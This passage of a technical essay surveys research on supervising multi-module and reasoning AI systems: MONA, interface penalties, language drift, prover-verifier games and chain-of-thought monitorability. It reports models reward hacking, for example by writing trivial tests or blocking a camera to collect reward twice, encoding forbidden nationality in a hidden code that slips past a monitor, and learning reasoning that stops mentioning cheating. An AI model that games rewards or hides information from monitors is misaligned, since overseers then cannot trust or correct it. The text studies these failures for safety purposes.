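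Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could affect earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass, such as ones that all had the same expected output. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

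The second setting closely resembles an interface between two modules. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then use only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so the model could gain a lot by passing the nationality on.

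Ordinary training produced a hidden code. The model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the tone of the summary changed. The summary described low debt and stable work for a Welsh applicant, whom the model should accept, but cast doubt on the same facts for an otherwise identical English applicant, whom it should reject. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on performance, and the decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

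This is leakage as defined earlier, and the monitor's penalty, a job loss, did not prevent it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the hidden code still appeared. Whether the code appeared depended on whether the reward for the decision reached the step that wrote the summary. Similarly, joint training of concept bottleneck models left some leakage even when the concept loss had a large weight.

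The third setting was a simple grid world. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera sees the box and ends the task. An agent that plans further ahead can block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with MONA did not learn to do this, while agents with a longer planning horizon did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to this behavior in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. This checks the original results more than it independently replicates them.

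### Why the source of the forecast matters

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an approval based on outcomes. In the loan setting, they passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision model and used the quality of the resulting decision as the approval for the summary. The hidden code came back, as the model learned to express nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone.

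Optimas gets its preference data in a very similar way, by running downstream modules on a candidate message and recording the final reward. The loan experiment suggests that an Optimas-style local reward could also train a module to leak information, even though each module has its own reward and no gradient passes between modules. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The Optimas systems had no forbidden information to pass on, and Wu and colleagues did not measure leakage.

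Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing the approval by how much it depends on real outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves after the proposed step, but this is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best choice will often be to predict how useful the step is if the AI system carries on, since people can usually judge a plan more easily than they can produce one. Prediction markets rank lower, because traders might notice a hidden code and bet that it will succeed. Simulations of what happens next rank lower still. Approval computed from the actual final reward ranks last, and is ordinary reinforcement learning.

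### What MONA gives up

MONA should almost always achieve a lower measured reward than ordinary training, since it doesn't maximize the total. Whether that makes the system worse depends on how well the reward reflects what people want. In the programming test, MONA earned a lower reward but produced better code. But when the reward is accurate, MONA could prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 Go match, for example, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37, which turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty finding it.

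In the grid world, the researchers added noise to the approval, which roughly imitates a poor overseer. Agents then needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well. With moderate noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to discover the camera trick. A developer of a composite system could make a similar compromise by letting a module learn from the next module's reward but not from the final result, though the two modules could then develop a code between themselves.

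MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognized the test cases and returned the expected outputs. A module can also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad output is useful. The method therefore works only if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

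Human approval is expensive, so a developer would probably train a model to supply it. Heath has built a set of tests for noisy, misspecified and learned approval in the grid world. He thinks the main engineering challenge is to train an overseer with enough foresight to guide the system without making reward hacking possible again.

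## Can a penalty keep messages between modules readable?

An interface regularizer lets the outcome signal reach the upstream module but adds a penalty for messages that stray from a chosen form. The training loss becomes

L = L_task + β · L_interface

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The λ(z − 1)² of the two-weight system was one such penalty, but it required knowing the right message in advance. The penalties in this section need only a general standard, such as ordinary English. They can keep text fluent, sometimes without any loss of performance, but fluent text can still misdescribe its subject.

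### Three kinds of penalty

A divergence penalty compares the upstream module's messages with a reference language model. For an input x, the module sends message z with probability p(z|x), and the reference model gives that message probability q(z). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all possible messages:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z|x) · ln[p(z|x) / q(z)]

The penalty is zero if the module's distribution over messages matches the reference model's, and large if the module often sends messages that are improbable under the reference model. A general model of English doesn't receive the module's input x, so it can penalize odd English but not false statements. Using a frozen copy of the upstream module, which does receive x, also discourages messages that the original module would not have sent about that input.

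An information penalty limits how much a message reveals about the input:

I(x; z) = average over x of D(p(z|x)‖p(z))

Here p(z) is how often the module sends z overall. If half the pictures show cats, half show dogs and the module always names the animal, the message carries one bit. Since p(z) is hard to compute, developers can substitute a fixed, simple distribution, which gives a value at least as large as the true one. The penalties on concept bottlenecks described earlier work in a similar way. Limiting the amount of information doesn't control its content, so a module limited to one bit could signal whether the picture was taken indoors instead of naming the animal.

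Developers can also restrict messages to a fixed set, which amounts to an infinite penalty on everything else. A message from a set of M can carry at most log₂ M bits. For instance, a typed record that holds one of 20 object names and a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 199 has 4,000 possible values, so it carries at most 12 bits. This record would erase the earlier colour code, because 1.003 and 1.001 metres both round to 100 centimetres. Ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 100 bits, which leaves much more room for leakage.

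Developers can train modules to send discrete messages with reinforcement learning or the Gumbel straight-through estimator. The estimator sends a sampled word forward but approximates the gradient by computing it as if the module had sent a smooth mixture of words.

### A three-word example

Suppose the upstream module has to describe a photograph of a child in one word. The reward is the probability that the downstream module then succeeds, and "punk" happens to give the highest reward. The last two columns show the message distribution that maximizes the average reward minus β · D(p‖q).

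| Word | Reference q | Reward R | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 70% | 0.6 | 73.2% | 14.7% |
| kid | 29% | 0.5 | 24.8% | 0.8% |
| punk | 1% | 0.9 | 1.9% | 84.5% |

The best distribution is each reference probability multiplied by e^(R/β), with the products rescaled to add up to 1. At β = 0.5, the three products are 0.70 · e^1.2 = 2.32, 0.29 · e^1 = 0.79 and 0.01 · e^1.8 = 0.06. Their sum is 3.17, so "child" gets 2.32/3.17, or about 73%.

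The strong penalty keeps the module's language almost unchanged, and the system succeeds 58% of the time. The weak penalty raises success to 85%, but "punk" now usually means a child. As in the two-weight system, this tradeoff would disappear if the downstream module could learn to respond equally well to "child".

### Agents that learned to negotiate

Researchers call this kind of change language drift. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues gave an early example in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They trained small networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had its own hidden values for the items, which added up to 10 points. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised against each other with their points as the reward.

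Lewis and colleagues used two methods to keep the agents' messages close to human language. They updated only one of the two agents, because updating both made them diverge from human language. They also followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on human dialogues.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1. Its perplexity on human messages, which is lower when a model's language is closer to people's, rose slightly, from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this could reflect a different bargaining strategy instead of worse English. Against people, the average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues give no figures for training without the protections, so the experiment doesn't show how much the protections lowered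 the agent's scores.

Some phrases did change their function, although the sentences were good English. An agent that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message sometimes began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, so "Deal" no longer meant that the agent accepted. Lewis and colleagues suggest the agent had learned from the human dialogues that people rarely continue to bargain after such an opening.

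### A translation game with a measurable interface

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a system in which they could measure drift directly. An upstream module translates French captions into English, and a downstream module translates the English into German. Both had already learned to translate from other texts. The upstream module's reward is

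R = ln p(German | English) + β₁ · ln q(English) + β₂ · ln p(image | English)

The first term is the task reward, the probability that the downstream module assigns to the correct German. The second rewards fluent English, as rated by a language model. The third rewards English that lets another model identify the photograph the caption describes. Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

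| Training | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (message) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Upstream module frozen | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Task reward only | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Task and image | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| Task and fluency | 27.7 | 23.6 |
| Task, fluency and image | 28.1 | 24.8 |

Training on the task reward alone raised the German score by 8 points but more than halved the English score. The extra terms preserved most of the English and also improved the German, probably because the downstream module had learned from real English and worked less well on drifted messages.

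Keeping messages readable may still lower translation quality here. A single network that translated French directly into German scored 30.7, about 2.6 points above the best pair of modules. The comparison is imperfect because the direct network was also trained differently.

### How fluent text can drift in meaning

A fluency reward can't measure accuracy because it depends only on the message, not on what the message describes. If a module swaps two equally common nouns throughout its messages, a language model may rate the new sentences as highly as the old ones. The same kind of symmetry let a driving system confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop correctly. In the three-word example, the strong penalty worked only because "punk" was rare. If the reference probabilities of "kid" and "punk" were swapped, the module would use "punk" for a child 43% of the time, even at β = 0.5.

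The example comes from one of Lee and colleagues' models, trained without a fluency or image term. Its upstream module used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the modules must have developed the usage together. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often with the fluency term and found none after adding the image term.

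Fluent messages can also lose details. One French caption described an American football player in white and red. With the fluency term, the English became "a player of white and red talking to a coach", which omits the sport. When Lee and colleagues used a language model trained on Wikipedia, leaving out the image term made the messages slightly more fluent but further from the human translations (an English BLEU of 21.6, versus 23.7 with the term). The image term helps because it ties the message to something outside the two modules.

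### Repeated imitation as an alternative

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used the same game but replaced the penalty with a repeated cycle. Each cycle began by training copies of both modules jointly on the task. The upstream copy then translated a set of French captions, and the original upstream module trained for a few steps to imitate those translations. Finally, the original downstream module adapted to the new messages while the upstream module stayed fixed.

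The idea is that brief imitation passes on regular language habits more easily than odd ones. In most rounds, a language model did assign higher probability to the imitating module's English than to the English that module had learned from.

The table compares this method with several others. "Improbability" is the average negative log-likelihood of the English under a language model, so lower values mean more fluent English. "Image found" is how often another model picked the right photograph from a set of 20 using the English caption.

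| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Improbability | Image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Upstream module frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Joint | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Joint, length limit | 26.9 | 23.4 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Joint, human translations (weight 1) | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Joint, human translations (weight 5) | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
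| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German and the most fluent English, but its captions were no better for finding images than those of the untrained system. Joint training with an added loss on human translations did better on that measure. Rare words still caused errors, as when a caption about a man cooking burgers on a black grill became "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue".

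Every message in this game consisted of discrete English subwords, and joint training still ruined the English, so discreteness alone gives little protection. The length limit, a crude cap on information, protected the English better. It kept messages no longer than the reference text, nearly doubled the share of images found, and lowered the German score by only 0.2 points. But the messages remained almost as improbable as before.

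The divergence penalty did surprisingly badly. With a language model trained on captions as the reference, it produced worse German and worse English than joint training without a penalty. Lu and colleagues tried several values of β and found none that worked better. They explain the failure by splitting the penalty into two parts:

D(p‖q) = −H(p) − average of ln q(z)

H(p) is the entropy, or randomness, of the module's messages. Minimizing the penalty therefore makes the messages more random as well as more fluent. When Lu and colleagues kept only the fluency part of the penalty, both translations were better than under joint training, but the English still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning.

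A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found a weakness in each of the stronger methods. Joint training with human translations could collapse late in training, and seeded iterated learning made the model worse at predicting human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Drift in newer language models

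These early networks were tiny, and tests of drift between modules built from current language models are scarce. The closest recent study, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), is about the reasoning a single model writes before its answer. Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by having the models imitate written solutions. Other language models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed its final answer.

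Llama and Gemma models trained by reward produced solutions that were harder to follow than those from models trained by imitation, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. This suggests that drift arises when a model has to learn something new.

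Separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions. Models from other reward-trained runs had more trouble following the solutions than the corresponding imitation-trained models did. If modules drift apart like this, a developer can't assume that two separately trained copies will understand each other's messages.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that loosening any cap on divergence from human language raises the maximum reward. The theorem doesn't fully support their conclusion that developers can't constrain drift without hurting performance, because its measure of divergence covers the final answer as well as the working, and the extra reward can come entirely from changing the answers. In a composite system, developers can penalize the message and leave the downstream module's answers free, which did not reduce performance in the two-weight system. The theorem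 also gives no estimate of how much reward is lost, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it in experiments.

### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach rewards messages that a weaker reader can verify, instead of messages that resemble human text. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI on school mathematics. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover.

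The prover has two roles, which it receives through its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do so. Training alternates between the two models:

- The verifier learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, including those written by provers from earlier rounds.
- The prover then learns from the verifier's scores and the known answers.

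The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the batch. If V′ is positive, the reward is +V′ when the solution's correctness fits the prover's role and −V′ when it does not. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose a batch of four solutions from a helpful prover scores 3, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the first has V′ = 2 and earns +2 if it is correct or −2 if it is not. The other three each earn −1, even if they are correct, because they did not score above the average.

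For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. This prover, like the others in the study, had a small penalty for diverging from its starting model, so a weak penalty of this kind was not enough to keep the text readable.

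When training included the verifier, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model did. It was still less accurate than a prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the prover trained with the verifier and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

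The size of the verifier mattered. When the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The sneaky role may matter too, since rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier did not measurably help people, though that comparison came from a flawed pilot study.

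A solution can be easy to check without describing how the prover found the answer. Being easy to check is enough when messages between modules need to state a claim and give reasons for it, but not when they need to report what the upstream module did.

#### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and a second could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for accuracy, froze it, and trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer.

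The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's own version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that the prover in this version had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor result. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

In a composite system, the benefit of translating the solver's output depends on which text the downstream module receives. If it receives the translation, an auditor can read the same message that the module uses. If it receives the original output, the auditor sees only an accompanying description, like the boxes and lanes that a driving system displays alongside the vectors its planner uses.

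### What modules gain by exchanging vectors

Some researchers would drop readable messages altogether. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that a model loses information when it turns its internal state into text. One word from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits.

Most recent methods send the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values a language model has stored for the text it has processed. A receiver can attend to these vectors directly instead of reading a message and computing its own. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input instead of writing out its intermediate reasoning, and passes the growing cache to the next agent. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent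 Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four agents in which only the last produces text.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) provides the clearest comparison with text. It tested agents that exchanged text and agents that exchanged caches on the same 65 problems. Exact-match accuracy was 23.1% with text and 33.8% with caches, and the estimated time per problem fell from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds. The accuracy gain is seven more correct answers, so chance could account for part of it. The caches also averaged 279 megabytes per problem, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes.

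*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trained a converter between the caches of different models. When the receiver had not seen the sender's input, this method beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs. The method in Khare's *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needed no training and blended the sender's cache with the receiver's. The receiver began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than that of a single model working alone, but this comparison doesn't show that sharing caches is more accurate than sending text.

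These gains are a rough measure of what developers give up by requiring readable messages. But a higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of the vectors. *Draft-KV* (2026) examines whether a receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it receives. Developers can check this by sending the cache from a different problem. If accuracy doesn't drop, the gain came from something other than the message's content.

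A fair estimate of how much performance is lost by keeping messages readable would also compare trained vectors with trained text. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues raised the German score from 15.7 to 28.3 through training while keeping the English about as good as before, so comparing trained vectors with untrained text could make text look much worse than it needs to.

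## Can a model's written reasoning be protected from training on its answers?

Developers can shield a model's written reasoning from some of the pressure that training puts on its answers, but researchers have not shown that any technique shields it completely. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It combines two functions, a reasoner that turns a question x into reasoning c and an answerer that turns x and c into an answer a. The chain of thought is the interface between them, although in most models a single network does both jobs with the same weights.

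The written reasoning in this interface is meant to explain what led to the answer, and it can be useful without being complete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior, such as whether it is deceiving a user. This is a looser standard than module faithfulness, because a chain of thought may omit most of a calculation and still reveal a plan to cheat on a test. One common score multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81.

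Reasoning often reveals things that answers leave out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints and checked whether their reasoning or answers acknowledged the influence. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint, the answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. The models acknowledged the hint only in the answer in just 0.5% of cases, and in neither place in 11.8%.

Some proposed safety arguments depend on this interface. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) suggests that developers show that a model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability that the reasoning makes possible. In the terms used here, the first part tests whether the answerer is too weak to do the reasoner's job. The second part works only if the reasoning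 keeps its meaning during training.

### Why graders don't see the reasoning

The most common protection is to have graders score the answer without seeing the reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, includes this rule for automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

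*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares written reasoning to a network's internal activations because developers don't score it directly. Reinforcement learning changes the reasoning only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The reasoning may therefore contain information that training discourages in answers, including an intention to misbehave. Scoring the reasoning would remove this difference between reasoning and answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing reasoning directly can make it less revealing without eliminating the misbehavior.

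Penalties on messages helped to preserve their meaning in the previous section, but the most successful methods there had a reference to compare a message with, such as a photograph or a human translation. Developers usually have no such reference for what led a model to its answer. A grader can judge whether the reasoning looks acceptable, but acceptable-looking reasoning may not reflect what led to the answer.

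Leaving the reasoning ungraded has drawbacks. OpenAI found that optimizing the reasoning directly could improve performance in the short run, but considered the gain too small to justify the loss of monitoring. Users may also see raw reasoning that breaks a company's content rules. OpenAI suggested that a separate model could summarize or clean up the reasoning for users, so developers wouldn't have to train the reasoning model to write presentable text.

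The rule is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Limited direct grading may therefore do little detectable harm, but these incidents don't show how much would be safe.

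### How pressure on answers reaches the reasoning

Even a grader that never sees the reasoning can change it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026) identifies two routes, which the standard formula for reinforcement learning makes visible. Let θ stand for the weights of the network, R for the reward and b for the average reward on the same question. The update is proportional to

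(R − b) · [∂log p(c given x)/∂θ + ∂log p(a given x and c)/∂θ]

The first term in the square brackets makes the reasoning more or less likely, and the second does the same for the answer. The grader computes R from the answer alone, but R multiplies both terms.

One way that training on answers can affect the reasoning is through the second term, which changes the weights to produce better-looking answers. The same weights also produce the reasoning, so a network that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may generalize and avoid it in its reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues warned of this kind of indirect pressure in 2025.

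Training on answers can also affect the reasoning through the first term. Answers depend on the reasoning before them, so reasoning that avoids a subject often leads to an answer that avoids it. That answer earns a higher reward, so training reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

This can happen even if candid reasoning improves accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an answer that contains a certain word loses 1 point. The word is useful in the reasoning, but reasoning that contains it often leads to answers that contain it.

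| Reasoning | Correct answers | Answers with the word | Average total reward | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word | 90% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Omits the word | 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Training on the total reward makes the model omit the word from its reasoning, although this lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. Training on the task reward alone would make the model include it.

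The answerer could also learn to leave out the word no matter what the reasoning contains. The penalty would then be zero in both rows, and the pressure on the reasoning would end. The result may therefore depend largely on which function adapts first. If the word has almost disappeared from the reasoning by the time the answerer adapts, training will rarely sample reasoning that contains it and is unlikely to bring it back.

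#### Experiments with small models

Early experiments on this effect used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and puzzles about a detector. The model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learned which ones activated the detector. It then reasoned about whether a new object would activate the detector, and gave an answer with a short explanation.

The reward combined a score for solving the puzzle with a penalty if the explanation contained the word "detector". The measure of spillover was how often the word appeared in the reasoning, where it carried no direct penalty. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning completely.

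Another experiment used puzzles that the model could pass only by cheating. When the researchers penalized answers that contained a particular phrase related to the cheating, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning as well, and the model passed as many puzzles as before. In a third experiment, a language model judge penalized any explanation that discussed the cheating. The trained model then discussed it less in both its explanations and its reasoning.

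With the judge, the pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without any penalty, so penalizing answers reduced both task performance and monitorability. The lower pass rate may be temporary, since a single run of 40,000 episodes reached 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for runs of 10,000 episodes. But the reasoning in the longer run rarely mentioned the cheating, so a developer who watched only the task score might see it recover and miss the change in the reasoning.

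The researchers used toy tasks and designed the penalties to reveal the effect, so the figures are weak evidence of how large it is in commercial models. But the effect was not hard to find, because the word and phrase penalties were the first ones they tried. A separate study, *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises*, reports that when supervising outputs alone changes a model's reasoning, the changes can carry over to tasks outside the training set.

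### Separate models and targeted rewards

Each route has a remedy. The first is to use separate models for reasoning and answering, so that learning to write acceptable answers doesn't change the weights that produce the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed a version of this in which a "mind" reasons and a "face" writes the output.

A reasoner with separate weights is still trained on the total reward. In the example above, it would earn an average of 0.1 for reasoning that contains the word and 0.5 for reasoning that omits it. This may be why the two-model version only sometimes kept the word in the reasoning on the detector puzzles, with results that varied widely between runs.

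The second remedy sends each reward only to the tokens it concerns. The task reward trains both the reasoning and the answer, because good reasoning should lead to correct answers. The penalty on how the answer looks trains only the answer. With separate weights θᵣ for the reasoner and θₐ for the answerer, the two updates are proportional to

reasoner: (T − mean T) · ∂log p(c given x)/∂θᵣ

answerer: (T + S − mean of T + S) · ∂log p(a given x and c)/∂θₐ

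where T is the task reward and S is the score for appearance, which is negative for a penalty. In the example, reasoning that contains the word now earns 0.9 and reasoning that omits it earns 0.7, so training favors the more accurate reasoning.

A targeted reward is a selective version of the stop-gradient boundary described earlier, because it blocks only part of the outcome signal. It also resembles MONA, the step-level supervision method that kept later rewards from reaching earlier steps. On a single network, targeting leaves the shared-weights route open, because training on the answer still changes the network that produces the reasoning. Closing that route as well requires separate weights for the reasoning and the answer.

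Drori and colleagues report that their two remedies achieve a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that they improve monitorability, task performance or both without worsening either. Regular training puts the same kind of pressure on the system's outputs, so the comparison doesn't show that the reasoning stays as candid as it would without that pressure. It does suggest that developers can sometimes protect this interface without giving up task performance.

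Targeting requires the developer to separate the reward for the task from the reward for appearance, which was easy in the toy tasks. A word penalty is separate by design, but a person who rates a whole answer may respond to its accuracy, tone and caution all at once. If the developer uses that rating as the task reward, the rater's preferences about appearance still influence the reasoner's training.

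The answerer must also be able to meet the standard without help from the reasoner. It can easily leave out a word, but deciding whether an answer would reveal private information may take some thought, and a targeted reward doesn't reward the reasoner for that thought. The developer could count privacy as part of the task, but the privacy score would then shape the reasoning again.

Using two models has its own drawbacks, since developers have to store, train and run both. The earlier comparisons of planners and executors gave conflicting results on whether separate weights help or hurt performance. The jobs are also less separate than in Kim and Lee's system with a frozen solver, because the task reward still trains the reasoner through the other model's answers.

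### Rewarding the reasoning for disclosure

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewards reasoning for revealing what the model does. Two calls to the same frozen language model act as judges. The first reads the reasoning without the answer and decides whether it reveals a target behavior, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer. The second reads the answer without the reasoning and decides whether the behavior occurred.

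| First judge, from the reasoning | Second judge, from the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior revealed | Behavior occurred | +4 |
| Behavior revealed | Behavior did not occur | −2 |
| Behavior not revealed | Behavior occurred | −2 |
| Behavior not revealed | Behavior did not occur | 0 |

The first judge's conclusion has to match what the model actually did, so the reasoning is checked against a reference that an ordinary grader lacks. Reasoning that looks harmless earns no points for that alone, and it loses points if the answer shows the target behavior.

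The scheme gives the model an incentive to follow misleading suggestions. If a prompt contains one, the model earns 4 points for following it and disclosing that it did, but nothing for ignoring it and answering correctly. There is no separate reward for accuracy. *Learning to Be Monitored* acknowledges that neither the zero reward nor a penalty for diverging from the starting model is guaranteed to preserve general accuracy. The method also needs behaviors that developers can set up and verify, so it can't directly reward a model for disclosing a motive that nobody thought to test.

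### Why readable reasoning may not last

Neither the rule about graders nor the two remedies encourage the reasoner to write clear English. Korbak and colleagues think today's reasoning is readable because transformers, the networks behind most language models, need written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary sense. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less robust.

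According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, several developments are likely to make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Developers might also supervise the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite. The paper doesn't rule out such supervision, since it could make models reason more safely, and a large improvement in behavior might justify a small loss of monitorability.

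So far, ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have done less damage than this might suggest. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that training at the frontier scale of the time did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. It also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. A study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced models' ability to control the wording of their reasoning by more than a factor of ten.

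Other kinds of training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) describes training an open-weight model to imitate mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different characters. The model's monitorability score on hidden side tasks fell from 0.94 to 0.68, although it had no instruction to hide them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not attribute the decline to a particular part of its training.

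Korbak and colleagues also warned about new architectures that reason in internal vectors instead of text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes recurrent depth, a technique that leaves part of Astra's reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the original report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the technique. Hiding a model's written reasoning from graders can't protect the reasoning it does in internal vectors.

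Developers therefore have to measure monitorability during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures it both during training and before deployment. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability falls, a developer could return to an earlier version of the model, though this would lose whatever the later training had added.

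## How can outcome pressure reach a module despite a training boundary?

When developers choose between versions of a module by the system's final score, they can change what the module does even if no gradient from downstream reaches it. They also use final results to decide which examples a module learns from, how to rewrite its prompt, and which other modules it exchanges messages with. Choosing a version by its behavior is less common. A developer does this when they go back to an earlier version of a model because its reasoning has become harder to monitor.

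| Route | What developers select | How strong the pressure is | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) or settings such as the learning rate | A version of the module | Weak for one choice among a few versions, stronger if each winner seeds the next round | Rejected versions and their scores |
| Keeping only successful runs | Training examples | Close to reinforcement learning | Kept and discarded runs |
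| Prompt search | Each module's instructions | Varies, since a short edit can change behavior greatly | Every prompt version, with its parent and score |
| Searching over connections | Which modules exist and what each one receives | A single new link can bypass a module | Every candidate design, and logs of actual messages |

### Keeping the best of 16 versions

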